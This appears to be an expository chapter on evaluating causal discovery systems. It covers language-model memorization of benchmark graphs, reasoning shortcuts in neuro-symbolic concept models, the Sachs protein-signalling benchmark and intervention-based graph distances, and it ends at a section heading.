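
If a system returns the arrow smoking → lung cancer, there are at least three possible sources:

- It remembers that the published Asia network contains this arrow.
- It has learned from many texts that smoking causes lung cancer.
- It found evidence for the arrow in the records.

A model that copies the reference graph will agree with it even if the reference is wrong about the domain, so their agreement is not evidence about the domain.

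Textual knowledge is different. That smoking causes lung cancer is a fact about the world, and most people who know it also learned it by reading or from someone who had. A language model can have this knowledge without remembering any particular graph. Tench and Demeester asked GPT-5-nano about pairs of variables on which several algorithms disagreed:

| Network | Published edges the model could list | Correct about direction | Correct about whether a causal link exists |
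|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Nearly all | 100% | 68% |
| Sports | 2 of 15 | 100% | 92% |
| Property | None | 84% | 44% |
| Alarm | No answer | 83% | 52% |

The model could list almost none of the Sports network, but it answered questions about that network's variables better than questions about those in the Asia network, which it had evidently memorized. It can infer that goals affect the result of a match without recalling the published graph.

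Such knowledge is especially useful for working out the directions of arrows, which observational data often don't determine. In Kitson and Constantinou's experiment, the language models found 60% of the true arrows, compared with 80% for the algorithms. But they pointed 96% of the arrows they found the right way, compared with 77% for the algorithms. A human reader gives the same kind of help by pointing out which variable came first.

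Language models are less reliable for deciding whether one variable affects another directly. Of the wrong arrows they proposed, 31% joined a cause to an indirect effect, 30% joined two variables with a common cause, and only 7% were true arrows in reverse. Tench and Demeester give an example from Alarm, where a model might reasonably propose an arrow from a kinked breathing tube to a "shunt" (blood that passes through the lungs without picking up oxygen), but the published graph has no such arrow.

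A correct arrow is equally useful to a doctor whether it came from text or data. But if it came from text, its match with the published graph doesn't show that the system can find causes in data, and it gives little reason to trust the system where no relevant text exists. For example, a factory with unusual wiring or a shop with unusual customers may not work the way textbooks describe.

As with the Danish health data, a match with an expert graph may also reflect a shared mistake, because the language model learned from much of the literature the experts used.

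### Tests that separate the three sources

Several tests give different results depending on where the arrows came from. The table shows what one would expect if a system relied on only one source:

| Test | Memory of the published graph | Knowledge from text | Learning from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the benchmark's name | Succeeds | Mostly fails | Fails |
| Disguise the names but keep their meaning | Fails, unless the model recognizes the graph | Succeeds | Succeeds |
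| Replace the names with X1, X2 and so on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use an invented domain | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the names but change the mechanisms | Returns the old arrows | Returns the old arrows | Returns the new arrows |

In the last column, "succeeds" means recovering as much of the causal graph as the data allow. With observational data, that may be only the Markov equivalence class.

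Li and Russo built random graphs from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims found on the web. Nobody has published these graphs, so a model cannot have memorized them whole. But a language model can still do well by knowing the individual claims, which come from text. Allowing this is reasonable when the system is meant to use knowledge from text.

An invented domain removes both. One could simulate an imaginary machine and give its parts made-up names. Ordinary words in those names could still reveal the direction of causation. In Kitson and Constantinou's audit, words like "outcome" and "score" suggested effects, while "baseline" and "input" suggested causes. Srivastava and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which language models could not reliably infer causes from questions without domain knowledge. Current models are much stronger and may do better. Srivastava and colleagues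 also point out that invented domains do not show how useful a model would be to scientists, who can usually draw on some existing knowledge.

The most direct test is to keep the familiar variable names but change the simulator that generates the data. Suppose the arrow from smoking to lung cancer in the Asia network is removed and one from smoking to tuberculosis is added. Smoking and lung cancer are then independent in the simulated data, so a system that still returns an arrow from smoking to lung cancer did not get it from these data. The change must be detectable from data. Reversing the arrow from smoking to bronchitis, for instance, would not work, because the new graph is Markov equivalent to the original.

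Researchers can't change the mechanisms behind real data, but they can shuffle each column separately. This destroys every relation between the variables but keeps their names. A system that relies on the data should then return an almost empty graph, and any arrows that remain must come from something other than the data.

Many systems will fall between these extremes, and varying the amount of data can show how they balance the two sources. A system given 50 records from the altered Asia simulator can reasonably keep the familiar arrow from smoking to lung cancer, because so few records could easily mislead. It would be unreasonable to keep the arrow after 100,000 records. The coffee-shop system might keep it in both cases because it gives plausibility a fixed weight.

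## Digits and logic rules: a correct graph over mislabelled concepts

In the cases so far, the variables had known meanings: a column headed "smoking" contained records of smoking, and only the arrows were in doubt. A system that works from images also has to learn its variables, and names such as "pedestrian" or "left digit" describe only what the designers intended those variables to represent. The graph can therefore have every arrow right even if the variables represent something else.

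In the usual design, a neural network called a concept extractor turns an image into a few concepts, and a rule combines these into an answer. People often write the rule in advance, though some systems learn it. The training data normally contain only the images and the correct answers, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. If the task is to add two handwritten digits, the graph is left digit → answer ← right digit. This graph is correct by design, but the node named "left digit" may not contain the left digit.

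### Every digit wrong and every answer right

Suppose each digit is 0 or 1, and the rule is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the extractor reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, then for digits a and b the rule receives 1−a and 1−b. Two digits differ exactly when their opposites do, so (1−a) XOR (1−b) = a XOR b. The system therefore answers every question correctly while misreading every digit. More training images cannot correct this, since no pair of digits produces a wrong answer.

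The problem appears when someone reuses the extractor with another rule, such as AND, which gives 1 only if both digits are 1:

| True digits | Digits as read | XOR, true | XOR, system | AND, true | AND, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system now reports a pair of ones whenever it sees two zeros, and misses every real pair of ones.

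An extractor that takes both images as input at once can go wrong in more ways. For example, it could always set the left node to 0 and put the answer, a XOR b, in the right node. The rule then computes 0 XOR (a XOR b), which is correct but only repeats the answer the network has already worked out. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of the problem, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) count the possible mappings. The extractor can map each of the four digit pairs to any of the four, which gives 256 mappings. To get XOR right, it must map equal digits to equal digits and unequal digits to unequal digits. That leaves two options for each pair and so 16 mappings, 15 of them wrong. If the extractor processes each image separately, only the correct mapping and the swap remain.

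### When shortcuts exist

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. They assume that the image determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. The number of mappings that fit is then

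Σ_α 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data }

Here g is a combination of true concepts, α is a mapping from true concepts to reported ones, and β is the rule. The expression in braces equals 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. The correct mapping always fits, so a total above 1 means shortcuts exist.

If the extractor can learn any mapping and the data include every combination, the number of mappings that always give the right answer is the product of nⁿ over all answers, where n is the number of combinations that lead to that answer. This is 2² × 2² = 16 for XOR and about 5 × 10⁷⁸ for the sum of two digits from 0 to 9.

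A rule that gives every combination its own answer has no shortcuts. For example, 2a + b takes four different values for the four pairs of binary digits, whereas "a or b" gives 1 for three of them. Most useful rules discard information as "a or b" does. The number of shortcuts also depends on which combinations the data include, what else the training rewards, and which mappings the extractor can learn.

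If the same network reads each digit separately, addition has no shortcuts, because two copies of a digit c must add up to 2c, which determines c. XOR can still have shortcuts, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0.

To test whether training finds shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues trained three well-known systems on addition with all 100 pairs of digits. DeepProbLog computes the probability of each answer under the rule, the Semantic Loss penalizes a network for violating the rule, and Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth. They repeated the training until each system had 30 runs that fit the answers almost perfectly. When the network read both digits together, 96.7% of these runs learned a shortcut with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the Semantic Loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. No run learned a shortcut when the network read the digits separately.

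### Task accuracy and concept accuracy

Reading digits separately is not enough if the data leave out combinations. In another experiment, the systems saw only these sums, with the digits in either order:

- 0+6, 2+8, 4+6 and 4+8
- 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9

Suppose the extractor swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. All eight sums stay the same (for instance, 4+8 becomes 9+3). Solving the eight equations gives 36 possible mappings, although the paper counts 49.

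The table gives F1 scores out of 100, for the answers and then for the concepts:

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Sums, and labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Sums, labels and an entropy term | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |

With sums only, the concept scores are far below the roughly 10 that random guessing would give, so the networks were mislabelling the digits systematically, not just making random errors.

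In theory, labels for 4 and 9 are enough to determine the other digits. Once 4 is fixed, the sums determine 6 and 8, which then determine 0 and 2. Fixing 9 determines the other odd digits in the same way. In practice, the labels hardly helped until the researchers added the entropy term, which encourages a network to use all ten digits. Even when only one mapping fits all the training data, training may not find it.

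They also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from real driving videos. The system has to predict which of four actions are possible (moving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right) from 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "red light" and "road clear".

| Training | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
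| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4 and 100. The concepts are hard to recognize and some of the annotations are poor, so even training with labels for every concept reaches only about 60, which is a fairer comparison for 39.4. Still, the versions with better action scores have worse concepts, so someone who chose a version by its task accuracy would get worse concepts.

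Under a simplified driving rule, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so it can confuse the two and still stop every time. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the car's concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then mistake pedestrians for red lights and drive on. The car's explanations would also be wrong, because they would attribute a stop for a pedestrian to a red light.

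According to the survey, shortcuts do no harm if the goal is only to get correct answers on the same kind of data. But when a researcher presents the graph as evidence of understanding, that evidence depends on whether the concepts are labelled correctly.

### What the remedies cost

The counting formula also shows how much each remedy helps. These are the numbers for XOR when the extractor can initially learn any mapping:

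| Remedy | Shortcuts left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | None |
| Label the digits for one of the four pairs | 7 | Annotation |
| Label the digits for all four pairs | 0 | Annotation, which grows quickly with the number of concepts |
| Make the system redraw the images from its concepts | 3 | A second network, and poor results on complex scenes |
| Train on AND as well | 3 | Correct answers for a second task |
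| Read each image separately | 1 | Inputs must divide into separate objects |
| Report uncertainty about concepts | 15 | Several networks, or one more complex one |

Making the system redraw the images prevents it from merging two different pairs into one, but it can still exchange them. AND rules out swapping 0 and 1. However, neither rule distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0), so an extractor that sees both images together can still confuse these two pairs. Using AND and reading each image separately leaves no shortcuts.

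Simple images can require little annotation. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit as an anchor. According to the survey, the guarantee for such methods requires images of the same concept to form a distinct cluster, which is reasonable to assume for digits but less so for street scenes. On the driving data, researchers had tried four of the remedies listed in the survey, including anchors and full concept labels, and none prevented every shortcut.

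Training on several tasks greatly improved concept scores in a small experiment with the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. All three systems scored 0.0 when they learned only the sums, between 37.6 and 78.1 when they learned only the products, and at least 98.3 when they learned both.

It is easy to choose tasks that leave a shortcut, though. The survey's example uses two pairs, 4 and 5, and 3 and 2. An extractor that learns both sums and products could still swap 4 and 5, because their sum and product are the same in either order, although the survey says that only the correct mapping is left.

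Programs can check for this before training. The survey describes one called countrss, which estimates how many shortcuts a task allows and is part of the 2024 benchmark collection rsbench. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether the rules allow exactly one mapping, and traces shortcuts to symmetries such as the interchangeable 4 and 5. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines when symmetries do and do not account for the alternative mappings. Other work changes how the system applies the rules. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints in a single matrix. They find that how a system connects its rules to its network strongly affects how well it avoids shortcuts.

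When shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which concepts are doubtful. The bears method trains several extractors, usually five to ten, and rewards them for finding different mappings that all fit. Where they disagree, their average is uncertain. For the digits 1, 0 under XOR, the ideal output is a 50% chance of 1, 0 and a 50% chance of 0, 1. Many extractors can't represent this because they give each node an independent probability. With 50% for each, the pair 1, 1 would have a 25% chance, although it gives the wrong answer.

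NeSyDM, a 2026 method, avoids this with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step. The survey reports that it matches or improves on the bears method. Neither method removes shortcuts, but annotators can use both to find the concepts that most need labels.

### When the system also learns the rule or the graph

If the system learns its rule too, both the concepts and the rule can be wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must say whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data include every type of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The system can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This is right for all the training data, but for 2 followed by 3 it gives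 −1 instead of 1. The usual remedies help much less here. Even with accurate concepts, the system may learn the wrong rule.

Other systems have arrows among the concepts themselves, a design that *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) includes in its overview of the field. In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) learn such a graph with PC, LiNGAM or NOTEARS and use it to explain a classifier's decisions. They train the concepts on labels, which reduces the risk of shortcuts to the extent that the labels are correct. The labels for bird photographs come from an annotated data set, but for online fraud an automatic method extends a small sample of human labels. They stress that people must define the concepts beforehand and that causal discovery won't supply any that are missing.

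*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) automates the whole process of finding and naming concepts, learning a graph among them, and answering questions about interventions. An error in naming the concepts would carry over into the graph and the answers.

Causal discovery is unlikely to catch such errors. In the earlier example, B equals A 90% of the time. If an extractor swaps 0 and 1 for both variables, they still agree 90% of the time and all four frequencies stay the same. In larger graphs, swapping the two values of a variable leaves every conditional independence unchanged, so an algorithm that relies on independences will draw the same arrows. Inspecting the graph cannot reveal swapped values either, because the graph shows only the variables' names and the arrows between them. Inspection may reveal that two nodes have exchanged meanings, for example if an arrow runs from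 "pedestrian" to "wet road" because the first node really detects rain.

Correct reasoning over the graph does not fix mislabelled concepts either. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes a network follow a given concept graph and passes interventions along the graph's arrows. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) guarantees that its model's inferences respect the graph's causal meaning. If the node named "pedestrian" detects red lights, setting it to 1 will produce a valid inference about red lights rather than pedestrians.

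### Changing one thing in the picture

The simplest check is to label the concepts in a few dozen test images and measure concept accuracy. Ten images would be enough to reveal the swap in the XOR system. But if two attributes nearly always occur together, such as red lights and stationary cars, a node that detects one will also score well on the other.

A stronger test changes one real attribute of the input and leaves everything else alone. Only the matching node and its descendants in the graph should respond. Suppose the right digit is 1 and someone replaces the left digit, a 0, with a 1:

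| What the extractor has learned | Left node | Right node | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct digits | 0 → 1 | Stays 1 | 1 → 0 |
| 0 and 1 swapped | 1 → 0 | Stays 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Left and right exchanged | Stays 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| The finished answer in the right node | Stays 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

The answer is correct in every row, but each extractor produces a different pattern in the nodes. With the swapped extractor in the second row, only the left node changes, as it should. A test that recorded only which nodes responded would pass this extractor, so the test must also check the values. Bortolotti and colleagues deliberately accept such a swap in systems that learn their own rule, provided that the rule reverses it, but it is an error when the rule is fixed and the label is printed.

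Arrows among the concepts make the result harder to interpret. Suppose a driving system has the graph junction → red light → car ahead braking. If someone edits a photograph to turn the light green, the "red light" node should change from 1 to 0. The "car ahead braking" node may change because it receives information from "red light", or it may stay the same because the brake lights are still visible. The "junction" node should not change. If it does, it is probably detecting traffic lights instead of junctions.

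The edit can also mislead, because a pasted pedestrian brings sharp edges and different lighting that the network may respond to. Pasting in a litter bin of the same size is a control, because the "pedestrian" node should ignore it. A driving simulator avoids most of this problem because it can render the same street with and without the pedestrian. With either method, someone still has to choose which edits to make, and some edits distinguish rival networks much better than others.

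## A protein-signalling network: known edges and one edge tested by experiment

Changing one thing and checking what responds also works in living cells. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data* (2005), Sachs, Perez and colleagues learned a causal graph of 11 molecules in human immune cells. Most of its arrows were already well known to biologists, but two were not, and the researchers tested one of these with a new experiment. Their measurements became the protein data set on which Petersen, Eulig and many others have tried out algorithms and tests.

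### Eleven molecules under nine conditions

Cells pass signals from their surface to their interior through chains of molecules. One protein often switches another on or off by attaching a phosphate group to it. Sachs and colleagues measured nine signalling proteins and two fatty molecules, PIP2 and PIP3, in human T cells. They used flow cytometry with fluorescent antibodies, which gives a separate record for each cell.

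The cells came from nine experimental conditions. In two of them, the researchers only stimulated the cells in a general way. In each of the other seven, they added a chemical to inhibit Akt, Mek, PKC, the production of PIP2 or the enzyme PI3K, or to activate PKC or PKA. *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model* (Ramsey and Andrews, 2018) reports that the data cover 7,466 cells, which the original team reduced to 5,400 records by removing extreme values and sorting each measurement into one of three levels.

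The team then searched for a Bayesian network, a loop-free graph that specifies the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Each search started from a random graph and changed one arrow at a time, looking for a graph that was simple and fitted the data. The researchers ran it 500 times and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of the results. They told the program what each chemical targeted, but gave it none of the known connections. Afterwards they compared the graph with the literature:

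| Result | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Learned and well established, direction correct | 14 |
| Learned and well established, direction reversed (PLCγ → PIP3) | 1 |
| Learned, with only isolated earlier reports (PKC → PKA, Erk → Akt) | 2 |
| Well established but missed (PIP2 → PKC, PLCγ → PKC, PIP3 → Akt) | 3 |

This is very unlikely to be luck. The 11 molecules form 55 pairs, 18 of which have a well-established connection. By the urn formula used for the Danish health data, 17 pairs picked at random would include about 5.6 of the 18 on average, and the chance of including 15 or more is below one in 100 million.

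The correct directions are a bit less surprising than they seem, because the researchers had used chemicals to alter PKC and PKA, where 11 of the 17 arrows start. The data therefore already contained the effects of changing them. When the researchers repeated the search on 1,200 cells without the specific interventions, it found only ten connections and could not determine the direction of any.

The standard for the two less established arrows was also lenient. A connection counted as "reported" if the team could find at least one paper that mentioned it, in any kind of cell. The report for PKC → PKA came from rat heart muscle and the one for Erk → Akt from colon cancer. Biologists have studied these proteins so heavily that many wrong arrows would probably meet this standard too.

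### Suppressing Erk

None of the chemicals acted directly on Erk, but the graph still implies what would happen if someone suppressed it. Akt should change, because the graph has an arrow from Erk to Akt, but PKA should not, because the graph has an arrow from PKA to Erk and no path back. The prediction about PKA is useful because Erk and PKA are correlated, so someone who relied on correlations would expect PKA to respond as well as Akt.

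Sachs and colleagues tested this with small interfering RNA (siRNA), short strands of RNA that stop a cell from making a chosen protein. Erk has two forms, Erk1 and Erk2, which the original measurements had combined. When the researchers suppressed Erk1, phosphorylated Akt fell to about the level in unstimulated cells (p = 0.000094), while PKA did not change significantly (p = 0.28). Suppressing Erk2 did not affect Akt.

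Several rival explanations for the correlation between Erk and Akt predict something else:

| How the cell works | Akt when Erk is suppressed | PKA when Erk is suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Erk affects Akt, and PKA affects Erk (the learned graph) | Changes | No change |
| Akt affects Erk | No change | No change |
| Another molecule drives both Erk and Akt | No change | No change |
| The siRNA treatment disturbs the whole cell | Changes | Changes |

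The Erk1 result fits only the first row. The Erk2 result helps to rule out the last row, because if the treatment itself lowered Akt, it should have done so in that experiment too. Unless the Erk2 suppression was too weak to affect Akt, the result also shows that the graph was too coarse, because its single Erk node stands for two proteins that evidently differ in their effect on Akt.

By the ratio rule from the first section, this experiment is strong evidence. With invented figures, if the result has a probability of 80% when Erk affects Akt and 5% when it doesn't, which leaves some room for side effects, the ratio is 16. That is enough to raise a 20% chance that the arrow is right to 80%. Approval by the lenient experts in the earlier example had a ratio of 1.5, because they often approved wrong graphs too. It would take seven independent approvals of that kind to match the experiment,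 but seven matches with the same literature are not independent.

The search found Raf → Mek, which biologists already knew. This match is a reason to trust the method in general, but it is only indirect evidence for Erk → Akt. The same indirect evidence applies to PKC → PKA, which came from the same search, but the researchers did not test that arrow, and later evidence for it is poor.

That later evidence comes from Chen, Shen and Pan (2026), in *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference*. They used four statistical methods to check whether the data support four links on which the learned graph and the literature disagree. All four methods supported Erk → Akt, and none supported PKC → PKA or the three relations that the 2005 search had missed (two of which they tested together). These are tests of dependence within an assumed graph, so they can't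 establish the direction of a link on their own. Chen and colleagues add that Erk → Akt still needs direct experimental validation in T cells of this type, but their discussion of the result doesn't mention that the 2005 paper had reported an experiment in such cells.

The experiment does not show whether Erk1 acts on Akt directly or through molecules that nobody measured. The graph predicted that Akt would change, but not by how much. The researchers detected no effect on PKA (p = 0.28), but there may still be one. Ramsey and Andrews point out that the team did not also suppress Akt and measure Erk, so the influence could run both ways.

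### Several versions of the truth

Few real data sets come with both interventions and a reference graph, so this one became a standard test. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers from major machine-learning conferences. Of the papers that used real data, 35% used this as their only real data set. The team, which includes Karen Sachs, warns that the reference graph is not definitive and varies between studies.

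Part of the variation comes from the 2005 paper, which contains at least three candidates: the 18 well-established relations, the 17 learned arrows, and the 20 connections made by adding the three missed relations to the learned graph. *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* (2024) adds those three and turns the reversed arrow around. Ramsey and Andrews prefer a "supplemented" version that adds eight undirected connections, which the original team had reported with low confidence.

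The choice of reference network affects which algorithms look good. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) counts Erk → Akt among the "canonical" edges of the consensus network, but the consensus network that Chen and colleagues use doesn't contain it. An algorithm that finds this edge, the only one tested in its own experiment, therefore gains a point against the first reference and loses a point against the second. If the reference is the learned graph itself, a high score means that a new algorithm's graph resembles one that an older algorithm learned from the same data.

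Researchers differ in how openly they acknowledge that the arrows are disputed. *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026) describes a 17-arrow graph as "consistently accepted by the community". *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (October 2026) also uses 17 arrows but notes that several authors have challenged them.

### Loops and imprecise drugs

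Cell signalling is full of feedback, which a loop-free graph cannot represent. Sachs and colleagues suspected that feedback was why they missed three known relations. Other researchers delete an arrow to remove a loop, as *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) does with PIP3 → PLCγ.

Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, found signs of feedback in the measurements. In the accepted network Raf affects Mek, yet the chemical that inhibits Mek also changed Raf. When they required a loop-free graph, their method drew Mek → Raf. This arrow would count as an error against the accepted network, although it explains the change in Raf. When they allowed loops, they found evidence that Erk and Akt affect each other, and that two other pairs do too.

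They also found almost no visible dependence between Mek and Erk, even though Mek → Erk is one of the best-known steps in the network. This is a real case of the faithfulness failure described in the first section. An algorithm that relies on the data may leave the arrow out and lose a point for it, as Ramsey and Andrews's algorithm did. Together with the relations for which Chen and colleagues found no support, this suggests that an algorithm is unlikely to get a perfect score from these data. A system that did would probably have taken some of its arrows from the literature.

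Most of the chemicals used to intervene change a molecule's activity (how strongly it acts on others) rather than its amount. The Mek inhibitor stops Mek from acting on Erk, but it need not lower the measured level of Mek, whereas the textbook intervention do(Mek = low) would. To account for this, the original analysis replaced the measured value of an inhibited molecule with "low". Mooij and Heskes instead kept the measured value and let the equations for the molecule's direct effects change.

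The chemicals may also affect molecules besides their intended targets, which Eaton and Murphy call a "fat hand" intervention in *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*. They added the chemicals to the graph as extra nodes and learned from the data which molecules each one affects. In a longer version, *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, they report that this fits the data better than assuming that every chemical worked as intended. Such a side effect could also explain the change in Raf, since the Mek inhibitor might act on Raf directly, and these data alone make that hard to distinguish from feedback.

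Many studies avoid the issue by using only the 853 cells from one condition without a specific intervention, which discards most of the information about causal direction. Others, such as *FoundCause* (2026), pool all 7,466 cells and treat them as observational, so the chemicals act as unrecorded common causes of the molecules they affect. Mooij and Heskes also found an error in the published files, where 848 measurements of Raf and Mek are identical in two conditions.

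### What a good score amounts to

Most papers report structural Hamming distance. An empty graph has a distance of 17 from a 17-arrow reference, as *Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) pointed out early on. Starting from an empty graph, each correct arrow lowers the distance by one, each arrow between two variables that the reference doesn't connect raises it by one, and a reversed arrow leaves it unchanged. Brouillard and colleagues found that the best reported distances had levelled off at around 12, which means the graphs had about five more correct arrows than arrows between unconnected variables.

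Even one of the best recent results recovers only 29% of the true arrows. In *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration*, the winning combination of methods has a distance of 12 and no false discoveries, so its graph has five arrows, all correct, and is missing 12.

Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues (2026) give the number of correct arrows alongside the distance in *PACER*. PACER is their own method. The last column shows the average for random loop-free graphs with the same number of arrows and is not from their paper.

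| Method | Data | Distance | Arrows drawn | Correct | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | None | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NOTEARS | Observational | 16 | 6 | 2 | 0.9 |
| PACER | Observational | 21 | 25 | 9 | 3.9 |
| PACER | With interventions | 19 | 24 | 10 | 3.7 |
| CAM | With interventions | 35 | 46 | 12 | 7.1 |

NOTEARS has the smallest distance of all the methods Viñas Torné and colleagues tested, with two correct arrows. PACER with interventions has the best F1 score, 0.49, but its distance is worse than that of an empty graph. PACER clearly found more of the network than NOTEARS, but ranking the methods by distance would suggest the opposite. The researchers call the consensus network an imperfect reference.

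Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. NOTEARS has a distance of 16 here, 17 in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025), which used all 7,466 cells, and 22 in *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025), which used a reference graph with 20 edges. In the robustness study, a random graph has a distance of 33, an empty graph 17 and the best method 12. So beating a random graph is easy, but only the best of the 12 methods beat the empty graph by more than three points. According to *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021), the benchmark graph often varies by one or two edges between studies, and many published improvements are no larger than that.

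A good score on this data set therefore shows that a method recovers some well-known connections among 11 molecules better than chance. It is weak evidence that one good method is better than another, and weaker evidence that an unfamiliar arrow in the graph is right. The data allow a better test, in which one leaves out the condition for one chemical, learns a graph from the rest and predicts which molecules that chemical will change. Of the studies using this data set that Brouillard and colleagues found, fewer than 5% scored predictions about interventions. Such scoring is much more informative in large gene experiments, which have hundreds of interventions instead of seven.

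## Gene-perturbation data: scoring graphs on the effects of interventions

Biologists can now suppress hundreds of genes, one per cell, and measure how the activity of other genes changes. Nobody has a complete reference graph for these genes, so researchers have to score a learned graph on the effects it predicts. The scores differ in what they require and which mistakes they penalize.

### One wrong arrow, two distances

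Structural Hamming distance counts each missing, extra or reversed arrow as one mistake, whatever its consequences. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed a distance that instead counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention.

To predict what setting X does to Y, they use the parents of X, meaning its direct causes in the learned graph. If Y is one of those parents, the graph implies that setting X leaves Y unchanged. Otherwise the prediction is

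P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where Z stands for the parents of X. The formula compares cases with the same values of Z, so a common cause included in Z can't pass for an effect of X. All the probabilities on the right come from observational data. A pair counts as wrong if the prediction is wrong for at least one distribution that the true graph allows.

Suppose the true graph is A→B→C, where A is a fair coin, B copies A 90% of the time and C copies B 90% of the time. One learned graph has an extra arrow A→C, and another has A→B reversed. The table shows the probability that the second variable equals 1 after someone sets the first to 1:

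| Set | Measured | Truth | A→C added | A→B reversed | How the reversed graph gets its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | B is a parent of A, so A has no effect on it |
| A | C | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 | Among cases with the same B, A is unrelated to C |
| B | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | B has no parents, so the whole association counts as an effect |
| B | C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | The association really is an effect |
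| C | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Among cases with the same B, C is unrelated to A |
| C | B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | B is a parent of C, so C has no effect on it |

Both graphs have a Hamming distance of 1, but the intervention distance is 0 for the graph with the extra arrow and 3 for the reversed graph. The extra arrow doesn't affect the predictions because A carries no further information about C once B is known, so the arrow's estimated strength is zero. The reversed graph gets half the interventions wrong, although it is Markov equivalent to the true graph and so fits any amount of observational data equally well.

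One wrong arrow can cause errors in more pairs when the graph is larger, up to 2(p − 1) pairs with p variables. Peters and Bühlmann give a five-variable example in which one reversed arrow reaches this maximum, causing errors in eight of the 20 pairs.

Peters and Bühlmann prove that a learned graph has an intervention distance of 0 exactly when it contains every true arrow, however many false ones it adds. A graph that connects every pair of variables in a correct causal order therefore gets a perfect score. The false arrows would make effects estimated from limited data noisier, but the distance does not measure this noise because it assumes unlimited data.

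### Two readers of the same graph

The intervention distance also depends on how someone uses the graph. Suppose the learned graph omits A→B and contains only B→C. A has no parents in this graph, so the formula above gives the full association, 0.9, as the effect of A on B. This is correct, even though the graph has no path from A to B. The formula gets only one pair wrong, the effect of B on A. A person who looked at the graph would instead conclude that A affects nothing. They would be right about the effect of B on A but wrong about two other pairs, the effects of A on B and on C.

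Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, make this choice explicit. Their distance uses a strategy to turn the learned graph into a formula for each effect, and a verifier to check each formula against the true graph. It counts the incorrect formulas. If the strategy is to adjust for parents, the result is the structural intervention distance. They also propose a strategy that adjusts for all of a variable's ancestors, which assigns a low distance to graphs whose causal order is similar to the true graph's, and one that picks the variables for a statistically efficient estimate.

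Their distances also apply to Markov equivalence classes, where the right answer for some pairs of variables is that the graph does not determine the effect. They are also much faster to compute. For sparse graphs, the time grows with the square of the number of variables, while the original algorithm for the intervention distance needed slightly more than the fourth power. But calculating any of these distances requires the true graph, which researchers don't have for most real domains.

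### Comparing predictions with measurements

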